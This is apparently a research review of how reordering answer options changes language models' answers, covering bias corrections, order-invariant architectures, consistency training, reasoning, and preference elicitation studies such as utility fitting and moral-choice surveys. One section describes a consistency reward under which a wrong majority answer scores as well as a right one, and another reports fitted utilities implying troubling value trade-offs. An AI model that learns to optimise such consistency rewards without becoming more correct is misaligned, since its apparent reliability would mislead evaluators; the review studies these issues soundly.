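Reordering the answers changes some models' responses more than repeating the same request does. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang and colleagues tested five models trained to make decisions. All five gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a request, but shuffling the options changed 31–55% of the models' answers on MMLU-Pro. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, reordering shifted Jev's probabilities about four times as much as repeating the request did. On one dataset, the average shift was 0.168 with new orders and 0.042 with repeats, on a scale from 0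 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap).

Extra variation is useful only if it is related to errors, and it would not be related to them in a model that always picks the first slot. Neither of these studies reports whether the additional changes were concentrated on wrong answers.

A direct test would ask a language model each question eight times in one order and once in each of eight balanced orders. The researcher would grade the same answer, such as the one given in the original order, when testing both same-order agreement and agreement across orders. Otherwise, reordering might look better only because voting across orders had changed which answer was graded. The researcher would then fit a statistical model that predicts errors from same-order agreement and token probabilities, and check whether adding agreement across orders improves its predictions on new questions.

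A fair comparison between reordering and repeating the same order also requires sampling at a temperature above 0. At temperature 0, same-order answers almost always agree, so their agreement share can't rank questions, and reordering would look better automatically. Including token probabilities makes the comparison stricter. *Are You Doubtful?* comes closest to such a test, and found that the choices across orders added very little to the probabilities. But it predicted how many students would answer correctly, and it had no same-order repeats.

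Accounting for the direction of each flip might improve the measure. A flip away from the answer position a model usually favors is better evidence of a close or noisy choice than a flip toward it. The share of orders that agree counts both kinds of flip equally, but a score that includes a term for position could weight them differently.

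## Interventions that change order effects

A researcher can remove flips without adding to the model's knowledge, so flips don't measure what the model doesn't know. Suppose a program sorts the options alphabetically before the model reads them. Hafnium then always comes first, so a deterministic model gives the same answer whichever order the researcher started with. The flip rate falls to zero, although the model knows no more about metals than before.

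This shows that a model can be unsure and never flip, but not what flips mean when they do occur. A better test is to remove a bias and check how often the answers that replace the flips are correct. They should be correct about half the time if the model couldn't tell two options apart, and more often if the bias was overriding a real preference.

### Dividing out a preference for letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced a correction called PriDe. It treats a model's probability for a letter as proportional to the product of a prior for that letter and a belief about the option's content. The prior also absorbs position bias, because A normally comes first. With two options, this is equivalent to a position term. The method has four steps:

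1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each in several orders, so that every option appears once under every letter.
2. For each question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over these orders. Every letter has stood for every option once, so any remaining difference between letters comes from the prior.
3. Convert the averages back into probabilities, then average them over the questions.
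4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

None of these steps needs an answer key. Suppose a model's belief is 60% for hafnium and 40% for zirconium, and its prior is 70% for A and 30% for B.

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B | Choice | Probability of hafnium after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
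| A. hafnium, B. zirconium | 78% | 22% | Hafnium | 60% |
| A. zirconium, B. hafnium | 61% | 39% | Zirconium | 60% |

The correction removes the flip, but the model is still only 60% sure.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models. To measure bias, they calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of these figures. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, PriDe reduced the standard deviation by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 2.8 points, while the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of its chosen answer, stayed at about 86%.

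That measure captures an overall lean towards certain letters, not flips on individual questions. In their 2026 work on consistency training, which used PriDe as a baseline, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues counted how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the same verdict on a pair of responses in both orders. The last column below shows the rise in verdicts that were right in both orders divided by the rise in consistent verdicts.

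| Benchmark | Consistent, before / after PriDe | Right in both orders, before / after PriDe | Share of added consistent verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% / 46.2% | 22.2% / 38.9% | 80% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% / 69.1% | 22.1% / 66.2% | 95% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% / 52.8% | 26.2% / 41.5% | 72% |

These are net changes, but all three shares are well above one half. So on many of the pairs where the model flipped, it had detected which response was better, but a bias overrode that preference. On JudgeBench, however, consistency fell from 34.8% to 16.2% with PriDe.

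The answers PriDe changes tend to be uncertain ones. On MMLU, it changed 4.0% of GPT-3.5's answers, and those answers had an average original probability of 46%, compared with 86% for all answers. This is partly due to the arithmetic. If the prior favors A over B by two to one, dividing by it can change the answer from A to B only when A's original probability is less than twice B's.

Averaging each question over its own four orders has no such limit. It changed 15.1% of GPT-3.5's answers, and the changed answers had an average original probability of 63%. That is below the overall average, which supports the combined reading, but it is high enough to show that order can also change answers that look fairly confident.

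### Removing the labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tried two other changes to separate label bias from position bias. They shuffled the letters, for example into B, D, A, C, so that each letter could appear in any position. They also removed the letters and asked for the text of an option, so that only position could bias the choice.

For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, shuffling the answer letters barely changed the standard deviation (from 5.5 to 5.1 points), but removing them cut it to 1.0, so most of the model's bias seems to have been towards letters. Removing the letters reduced Llama-30B's standard deviation only from 8.5 to 7.0 and raised Llama-2-13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. More recently, a trained Llama judge was more sensitive to order than to labels on JudgeBench.

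Across the 20 models, removing the letters reduced the standard deviation on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points. Because accuracy also fell, by 2.1 points, better knowledge can't explain that reduction. But when the researchers removed the letters, they also began comparing the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters in open models, which could account for some of the difference.

### A model that cannot respond to order

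*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the model itself so that the order of the options cannot affect its answer. Language models normally get information about order from position numbers and from a rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones. Set-LLM drops that rule within the prompt and numbers every option from the same starting point. If the question uses positions 0 to 5, the options "hafnium" and "zirconium" both start at position 6.

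Set-LLM also prevents the tokens of one option from attending directly to those of another. Without this restriction, the model could not distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because "great" and "awful" would have the same position number. The options have no letters, because letters would put them in an order.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that this design gives the same output for every order of the options. In practice, they had to run the model at high numerical precision, because rounding errors can depend on the order of the calculations.

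The Set-LLM paper compares Set-LLM versions of five open models with ordinary versions trained on the same data. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% accuracy across answer orders, but it answered only 26.9% of the questions correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version answered 65.0% correctly in every order and the other 35% incorrectly in every order. Its agreement share is therefore 100% on every question, and using that share as a confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.5 and overstates accuracy by 35 points.

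An intermediate version with no information about word order, even within the question, is an even clearer example. Its answers never changed when the options were reordered, yet it scored only 32.1% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would score about 25%.

Egressy and Stühmer do not report how confident Set-LLM was, but nothing in the design forces its probabilities towards 0 or 1. It could give hafnium 51% and zirconium 49% and choose hafnium in both orders.

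Flips were still informative in the ordinary Gemma model. Its most common answer was right more often when it appeared under more of the orders, although the pattern was less clear on one of the four datasets. Making a model order-invariant removes this warning sign but may not remove the uncertainty behind it.

Gemma's average accuracy rose to 61.3% when tokens in the prompt could attend to later ones but kept their ordinary position numbers. This version was still sensitive to order, answering only 34.5% of the questions correctly in every order. So much of Set-LLM's accuracy gain did not depend on removing order effects, and the gain does not show that those effects had been hiding knowledge.

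### Rewarding consistent answers

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models more consistent. They adapted GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They pooled answers from different orders of the same question into one group and added a reward for consistency. They presented each multiple-choice question in five orders and each pair of responses in two.

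For multiple-choice questions, an answer gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. It gains another point if it matches the group's most common choice and loses one if it doesn't. The score also includes small adjustments for length and format.

| Answer | Correctness | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, most common | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right, less common | +1 | −1 | 0 |
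| Wrong, most common | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, less common | −1 | −1 | −2 |

When the most common answer is wrong, it gets the same reward as the right answer would, so training can teach a model to settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

Their ablation isolates the effect of the consistency reward by adding it to ordinary GRPO without pooling the orders. For Llama-3.1-8B, consistency rose on all seven benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, while accuracy fell on five and rose on two. On MT-Bench, consistency rose from 80.6% to 83.1% and accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2%. The changes are small, but they give no evidence that the model became more consistent because it knew more.

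The full method had larger effects. The main published comparison is between an untrained model that answers directly and a trained model that reasons first, which combines the effects of training and reasoning. The table below separates them. Each cell gives Llama-3.1-8B's consistency, then its accuracy. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions with four options, and its consistency figures are the agreement share over 24 orders.

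| Model and prompt | MT-Bench | GPQA | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 25.2% / 59.6% | 40.0% / 27.3% | 68.9% / 54.2% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.2% / 68.7% | 53.9% / 24.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% |
| Trained, direct answer | 85.5% / 75.1% | 54.1% / 31.0% | 77.9% / 66.5% |
| Trained, reasoning first | 88.0% / 77.6% | 57.2% / 32.1% | 81.9% / 67.9% |

On MT-Bench and TinyMMLU, training improved both consistency and accuracy, so the model may have become a better judge as well as a less biased one. On GPQA, its agreement share rose by 14 points when it answered directly, but its most common answer was right only slightly more often (30.8%, up from 27.2%). Agreement therefore overstated the chance that the answer was right by more than it had before training.

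The trained model's consistency also depended on how the researchers changed the prompt. On PreferenceBench, it was 87.2% when labels and positions changed together, as in training, but below 70% when either changed alone. If training had mainly made the model surer of its preferences, we would expect about the same consistency under all three changes.

### Reasoning before answering

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models on MMLU in English. They put every right answer at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the difference between each model's highest and lowest accuracy. The flip rate must be at least as large as this difference, because a 10-point difference requires at least 10% of questions to change from right to wrong. The table shows the difference for five of the models, with and without an instruction to think step by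 step.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, with five worked examples | Step by step, with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Reasoning reduced the difference for six of the eight models without worked examples and for seven with them, but GPT-5.2's difference increased when worked examples were included. Large differences remained with reasoning in some other languages. GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English.

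The worked examples increased Qwen3-1.7B's difference from 15 to 57 points when it answered directly, even though they took no knowledge away from the model. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the right answers in the examples may have been unevenly spread across the letters. If so, the examples biased the model without making the test questions any harder.

When a model flips less often after reasoning, it might be less uncertain, because working through a calculation can give it an answer it didn't have before. But reasoning might instead have removed a bias, since a bias correction can produce similar results. When the untrained Llama model reasoned before judging MT-Bench pairs, about 83% of the added consistent verdicts were right. The figure was 80% for PriDe, a bias correction that adds no reasoning.

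On GPQA, reasoning raised the same model's agreement share from 40.0% to 53.9%, but its most common answer was right slightly less often (26.6% of the time, down from 27.2%). This result shows that a model can flip less often without knowing more. It doesn't show that a model can flip less often without becoming more confident, because this model's confidence may also have risen.

Reasoning can also make order effects more extreme. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that severe position bias was more common when judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Reasoning concentrated their probabilities on one verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities on MT-Bench pairs was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it.

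A judge that gives the first response 55% in both orders has a mild bias, and averaging its probabilities across the two orders produces an even split. If it instead writes an argument for whichever response comes first, it may give that response nearly 100% each time. Reasoning could therefore reduce the number of flips while making the remaining ones look more confident. The two studies also used different tasks, and reasoning may help more with exam questions that have a right answer than with judgments of quality.

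Even on exam questions, more reasoning doesn't always reduce the flips caused by reordering answer options. In Facet-Probe, a larger thinking budget did not reduce them. To find out what reasoning contributes, a researcher could first correct for position bias, then test whether reasoning still reduces flips and improves accuracy.

### Reading the answer differently

Flip rates can change even when the model and its output stay the same. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of reading four open models' answers to MMLU questions. One took the letter with the highest probability at the start of the response, and the other used a trained classifier to find the choice in the written text. They shuffled the options and calculated the entropy of each model's answers, where 0 bits means the same answer every time.

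| Model | Letter and written answer disagree | Entropy, letter | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For three of the models, the written answers were much more consistent than the answers taken from letter probabilities. A response might begin with "Sure!" before naming an option, so the letter probabilities at the start may not match the answer that follows. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% when scored by letter probabilities and 50.8% when scored by its written answers. Many of its apparent flips therefore came from using the letter probabilities instead of the written answers.

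Refusals may explain some of the difference for Llama 2 7B, because a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. It refused to answer any of the 895 questions in one category about moral scenarios. But Gemma rarely answered outside the listed options, so refusals can't explain most of its improvement. The gap between the two methods should be smaller in models that reliably begin their answers with a letter when asked, as Mistral usually did.

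Accuracy also depends on how researchers combine a model's judgments from the two orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B judge pairs of responses from RewardBench in both orders. Taking its most likely verdict in each order and combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy. Averaging its probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods differ only when the verdicts conflict, so the probabilities behind those conflicts still contained information about which response was better.

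### Which explanations remain

PriDe's results on pairs are the best evidence here that a model can flip its answer even when it can tell the options apart. Set-LLM shows that a model can also be wrong or unsure without flipping. Comparing letter choices with written answers shows that some flips result from how the answer is measured and are not evidence about the model's uncertainty.

Training and reasoning usually change several things at once, so when accuracy and consistency rise together, the result fits both explanations. The GPQA results are more informative because consistency rose with little or no gain in accuracy. None of these interventions shows that flips are unrelated to uncertainty in ordinary models, and the combined reading still predicts more flips where a model is less sure.

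## Choices about values, where there is no right answer

An answer key can show whether a model answered a factual question correctly, but there is no key for which of two outcomes the model prefers. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, told GPT-4o mini about a son who could build a Lego castle from instructions and a daughter who could design a garden to go with it, then asked which child was smarter. The model chose whichever child was named first. A researcher who had tried only one order might have reported a gender bias. Chance could also explain the different answers, because the example has only one answer in each order.

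When reordering the options makes a model flip its answer to an exam question, researchers can check whether such flips are more common among wrong answers. Preferences have no answer key, and the model's choices are most of the evidence, so whether it seems to have preferences at all can depend on how researchers interpret the flips. If flips express indifference, a model can flip on many pairs of options and still have a coherent ranking with some ties. If they come from a bias toward one position, they may hide real preferences. The model could also have no stable preference until the format of the question creates one. Researchers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether preferences estimated from some choices predict other choices, or how the model behaves in other settings.

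### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and pooled the answers into one probability per pair. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose the most informative pairs to ask about next.

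They then fitted Thurstone's model, giving each outcome its own mean utility and variance. Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also answered more decisively, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values looked troubling, as when GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

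### The claim that a repeated "A" means indifference

Even the best models flipped on some pairs. On pairs where GPT-4o had no confident preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that these flips are a learned way to express indifference. A model that must choose but has no preference could pick the same letter in both orders. Averaging the two orders would then give a 50–50 split, which is how a utility model represents a tie.

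Their main evidence is that averaging both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, across a wide range of models. They also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between money and a car. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. When the amount was $3,000, it chose whichever option was labeled "A". They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car.

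### Why the evidence also fits a constant push

A constant bias toward one position would produce the same improvement in fit. Suppose a model prefers one outcome by 1 on the log-odds scale and has a bias of 2 toward whichever outcome comes first. It chooses the preferred outcome 95% of the time when that outcome comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. A utility model with no position term can't fit both rates, because it predicts the same rate for every pair with the same utility gap. Averaging over the two orders gives 61% for every such pair, which the utility model can fit.

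Averaging would also improve accuracy on held-out pairs. In the second order, the model usually chooses the outcome it values less, so even a perfect estimate of its utilities would predict the wrong answer. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the outcome it values more 61% of the time. The better fit shows that order affected the choices and that averaging removed much of the effect, but not that the model was indifferent on pairs where its choice flipped.

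The car example has the same problem. Suppose GPT-4o values the car as much as $5,000, and the value of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, as Mazeika and colleagues assume when they compare quantities of a good. Suppose also that "A" gets a constant bonus of 0.6.

| Money offered | Better option without the bonus | Difference in value | Choice in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | 1.61 | Car twice |
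| $3,000 | Car | 0.51 | "A" twice |
| $10,000 | Money | 0.69 | Money twice |

This model reproduces all three results, yet it values the car at $2,000 more than the sum on which it flips. A default rule, under which the model picks "A" only when it is undecided, fits the results equally well. Each model's flips tended to favor the same letter, which is consistent with both explanations, because a constant push would also favor the same letter on every pair.

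Treating every flip as a tie can hide preferences when order has a strong effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed experiments on whether models favor model-written text, especially their own. Across 27 runs, order decided between 8% and 84% of choices, with a median of 40%. These choices changed a model's measured preference for one source of text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42.4. However, they had almost no effect on the estimate of whether models favor their own text. Order decided 42% of the choices that involved a model's own text and 41% of the others, so its effect largely canceled out.

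### Tests that could separate the explanations

In the hypothetical example, the model would flip for any sum between about $2,700 and $9,100. A researcher could find GPT-4o's actual limits by raising the price in small steps. If it flipped only between $2,900 and $3,100, it would be reasonable to call it indifferent. If its range were as wide as the example's, it would be treating very different sums as ties. The width of the range would show how large a difference in value can go undetected when the model flips, but not which rule the model follows, because either rule could produce a range of any width.

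A researcher could ask the model to choose between two options of equal value, such as $3,000 and $3,000, or $3,000 and "three thousand dollars" so that the model can't simply recognize an exact copy. Any lean toward "A" then shows the strength of the position effect when the options don't differ in value. Comparing this with pairs that differ widely in value would test whether the effect is constant, because only a constant effect would shift the log-odds equally on both kinds of pair.

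*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes close to this comparison. It isolates the position effect by taking half the sum of the utility differences inferred from the two orders. The effect was concentrated on close options, so the single position term in the paper's main statistical model is an average over the choices tested. If the inferred differences are on the log-odds scale, this concentration counts against a constant position effect. A position effect that varied with the type of option could produce a similar pattern even if the language model weren't indifferent between any of the options.

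**Neutral labels.** If a model's choices flip because it favors the letter "A", replacing the letters with arbitrary codes should reduce the flips. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tried this with a Qwen model that chose between images for 300 prompts about different cultures. With two-character codes as labels, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance, and changed its choice across orders on 62.7% of the prompts, so its bias was toward the position. This does not rule out indifference, because a model with no preference could default to the first position instead of a letter.

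Mazeika and colleagues also varied the labels, using pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities were highly correlated across these versions. But if each version averages over both orders, as in the main experiments, a bias toward one label largely cancels before the utilities are compared. The check is evidence that the ranking is stable, but it provides little evidence about what causes the flips.

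The most direct test is to offer the model a **"no preference" option**. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ran a version of this test with GPT-4o in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked about every pair of the 11 countries from the comparison of human lives in *Utility Engineering*, in both directions, three times each. One variant used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The other used a four-point scale that forced GPT-4o to lean toward one country.

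With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so every country scored 0.50. With the four-point scale, it favored some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask about them.

The result counts against a simple version of the indifference claim. If GPT-4o had no preference and always chose the same side of the scale as a placeholder, averaging both directions would have given every country about 0.50 on the four-point scale too. The unequal scores suggest that it leaned toward some countries, even though it would say "No preference" when allowed. The leanings might be too weak for the model to state as a preference, or training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, whatever its forced choices show. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate the second possibility, noting that a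 model may deny such a preference when asked about it directly. The four-point scale also differs from a choice between "A" and "B", and Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating how many lives GPT-4o would trade.

The position of a neutral option can affect whether a model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options on a test of social bias that let the model abstain. The model switched between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of the items when only the positions changed. These switches mostly canceled out, so a single rotation would have misstated the overall abstention rate by 0.21 percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is indifferent about a particular pair would still need to try the neutral option in more than one position.

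### What a fitted variance contains

The fitting procedure attributes any inconsistency in the language model's choices to variance if that improves the fit, whatever caused the inconsistency. An outcome's fitted variance therefore may not reflect the language model's own uncertainty about how much it values that outcome.

The hypothetical model that values a car at $5,000 has no randomness. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the car 100% of the time against sums below about $2,700, 50% of the time against sums between about $2,700 and $9,100, and never against larger sums. A normal curve fitted to these results would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on the log scale, about the size of the bonus for "A". This spread would look like noise in the model's values, although the inconsistency comes entirely from a fixed bias toward "A".

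Sampling temperature can change the variance too. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted means barely changed across temperatures, with correlations above 0.99. This stability supports the ranking of outcomes, but it does not test whether the variances measure uncertainty.

A model's choices may also follow more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 American cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. The models saw every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. Chawla and colleagues then compared how well a single noisy ranking and a mixture of up to five rankings predicted the models' choices. In the mixture, each answer comes from one of the rankings, chosen at random, and each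 ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model with some added guessing.

The mixture often predicted held-out pairs better, especially for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities show how a mixture of rankings could inflate a variance. Two of its fitted rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third by population, while its main ranking placed Denver 41st. A single Thurstonian fit would probably put Denver somewhere in between and give it a large variance. That variance would look like one vague impression of Denver's size, even though several distinct rankings fit the model's choices better.

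Chawla and colleagues also tested whether any single ranking could explain the choices, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. The models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were fixed, so averaging over biased prompts was not the only cause.

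However, the condition applies to models in which every option has the same noise, whereas *Utility Engineering* lets the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The first beats the second almost every time, and the second beats the third 54% of the time, but the first beats the third only 58% of the time. This breaks the condition even though there is only one ranking. Unequal variances can't explain a cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

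The case for multiple rankings is therefore strongest where there are cycles. The main predictive comparison used a Bradley–Terry baseline without a separate variance for each option, and adding one might have narrowed the gap. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could also look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

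### Moral dilemmas and surveys

Pooling answers from both orders removes information that could help distinguish indifference from a position effect. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* keeps that information. Its MoralChoice survey tested 28 models on 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly preferable, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 dilemmas in which neither was. Each scenario appeared in three wordings and two orders, with five to ten samples of each version at temperature 1.

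The survey measures uncertainty as the average entropy within each version of a question. It measures inconsistency as how far the answers to each version differ from the overall average. When all versions have equal weight, the two add up exactly:

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within versions + inconsistency between versions

These hypothetical models show what pooling hides. For simplicity, they answer a single wording in two orders, and the entropies are in bits.

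| Behavior | Chance of choosing the same action in each order | Entropy within orders | Inconsistency between orders | Entropy after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks "A" | 100%, 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 50%, 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leans toward one action and toward "A" | 90%, 50% | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

The first two models look the same after pooling, and a utility model would treat both as indifferent. In MoralChoice, many models were more like the first than the second. They answered confidently, but their answers changed between versions of the question. This made three of OpenAI's smaller models look uncertain even in the clear scenarios, and manual inspection showed that both order and wording were responsible. Some small models from Google and BigScience were unsure in a more ordinary sense, because their answers were split in about the same way across versions.

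If flips mainly reflect indifference, inconsistency should be higher on the dilemmas than on the clear scenarios. The models' inconsistency scores changed little between the two sets, which suggests that inconsistency depended more on the model than on how hard the moral choice was. This evidence is limited because the scores combine the effects of order and wording. Models that gave more evenly split answers on the dilemmas also had less room to be inconsistent, since the two parts can't add up to more than 1 bit.

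MoralChoice also found some evidence of stable preferences. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear leanings on the dilemmas, equivalent to choosing one action about 80% of the time on average over all versions of a question. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to favor the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Because the results are averaged over both answer orders, a position effect alone would not produce that agreement. Similar training could produce it, and MoralChoice suggests training on human preferences as the likely cause.

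#### Survey answers after the order is randomized

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. For each question, they recorded the probabilities of the answer letters, then averaged them over all possible answer orders, or over a sample when there were too many.

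All the models had a substantial bias toward or away from "A", even when the letter was moved to different positions. In the original order, small models tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer, while larger ones spread it more widely. After averaging over answer orders, models that had not been further trained to follow instructions gave almost uniform answers to every question, whatever their size.

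That result could have different causes in different models, since averaging over orderings makes a model that always picks the same letter look like one that spreads its choices evenly. The small models' strong bias suggests that averaging produced much of their uniformity. In either case, the averaged answers don't reveal an opinion or identity that the order effect had hidden.

Models trained to follow instructions gave answers that varied more from question to question, but these were not reliably closer to the answers of real Americans. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, yet they were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models seemed to agree most with whichever social groups had the most evenly spread answers. A model with no particular views could therefore appear to share a group's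 views.

Order had less effect on a related measure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of American social groups. Changing the order of the options slightly lowered every model's score for how well it represented people, but did not change the overall ranking of models or the groups they most resembled. This is compatible with the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that evenly spread human answers could explain much of the apparent agreement with particular groups, because that explanation holds both before and after averaging over orders.

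Khan and colleagues compared the effect of format with real differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the answer scale, for example by listing "not at all important" first instead of "very important". They also varied whether the model replied with a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only one format could mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

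Not every study of values found a noticeable position effect. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten responses that reflected the values of different groups of countries. It balanced the positions of the responses and found a negligible link between position and choice, with every group below 0.09 on Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. But these figures combine all 17 models, so a lean toward early options in some could cancel a lean toward late options in others. The study also had only about one valid answer per model and dilemma (36,977 in total), so it could not count how often a model changed its answer to the same dilemma when the order changed.

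### Do fitted preferences predict behavior?

Several studies from 2026 reuse the method from *Utility Engineering*. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied it to GPT-5.1 with 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. The study tested all 10,296 pairs five times in each order. The fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the model's preferences, and 99.78% of sampled triplets contained no cycle.

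The second figure is less striking than it looks, because a model that chose at random on every pair would avoid a cycle in 75% of triplets. Many comparisons were also easy, because the descriptions came in sets of three (one followed a teaching principle, one was neutral and one violated it) and two-thirds of all pairs combined different types. Autenrieth treats order effects as indifference and pools the ten answers for each pair across both orders. A score of five out of ten could therefore mean that GPT-5.1 chose "A" every time or that it varied at random within each order. Analyzing each order separately could distinguish these cases. The study compared the model's preferences with those of education experts, but did not test whether the model's preferences predicted how it would teach.

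*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used 12,500 comparisons between 500 concepts to measure how coherent a model's preferences were. It randomized the order instead of balancing it within each pair, and set every variance to 1. Its margins of error do not correct for order effects. An intervention that made a model less biased toward one slot could therefore make it look more decisive without changing what it preferred.

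*Utility Engineering* itself includes a limited test of behavior. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to questions without "A" and "B", where a bias toward a letter can't affect the answer. The test is limited because the models still only stated what they would choose.

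Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. In the methods section, they cite the framework of *Utility Engineering* for these choices but do not state how they handled the order of the options.

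Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged best. Three judge models compared pairs of texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Difference between the prompts | How often the judges preferred the text named first | 95% interval |
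|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked highly or poorly | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome made little or no difference to the quality of the models' work. Appeals for effort raised the quality, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Harmful outcomes lowered it, so the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it in other settings.

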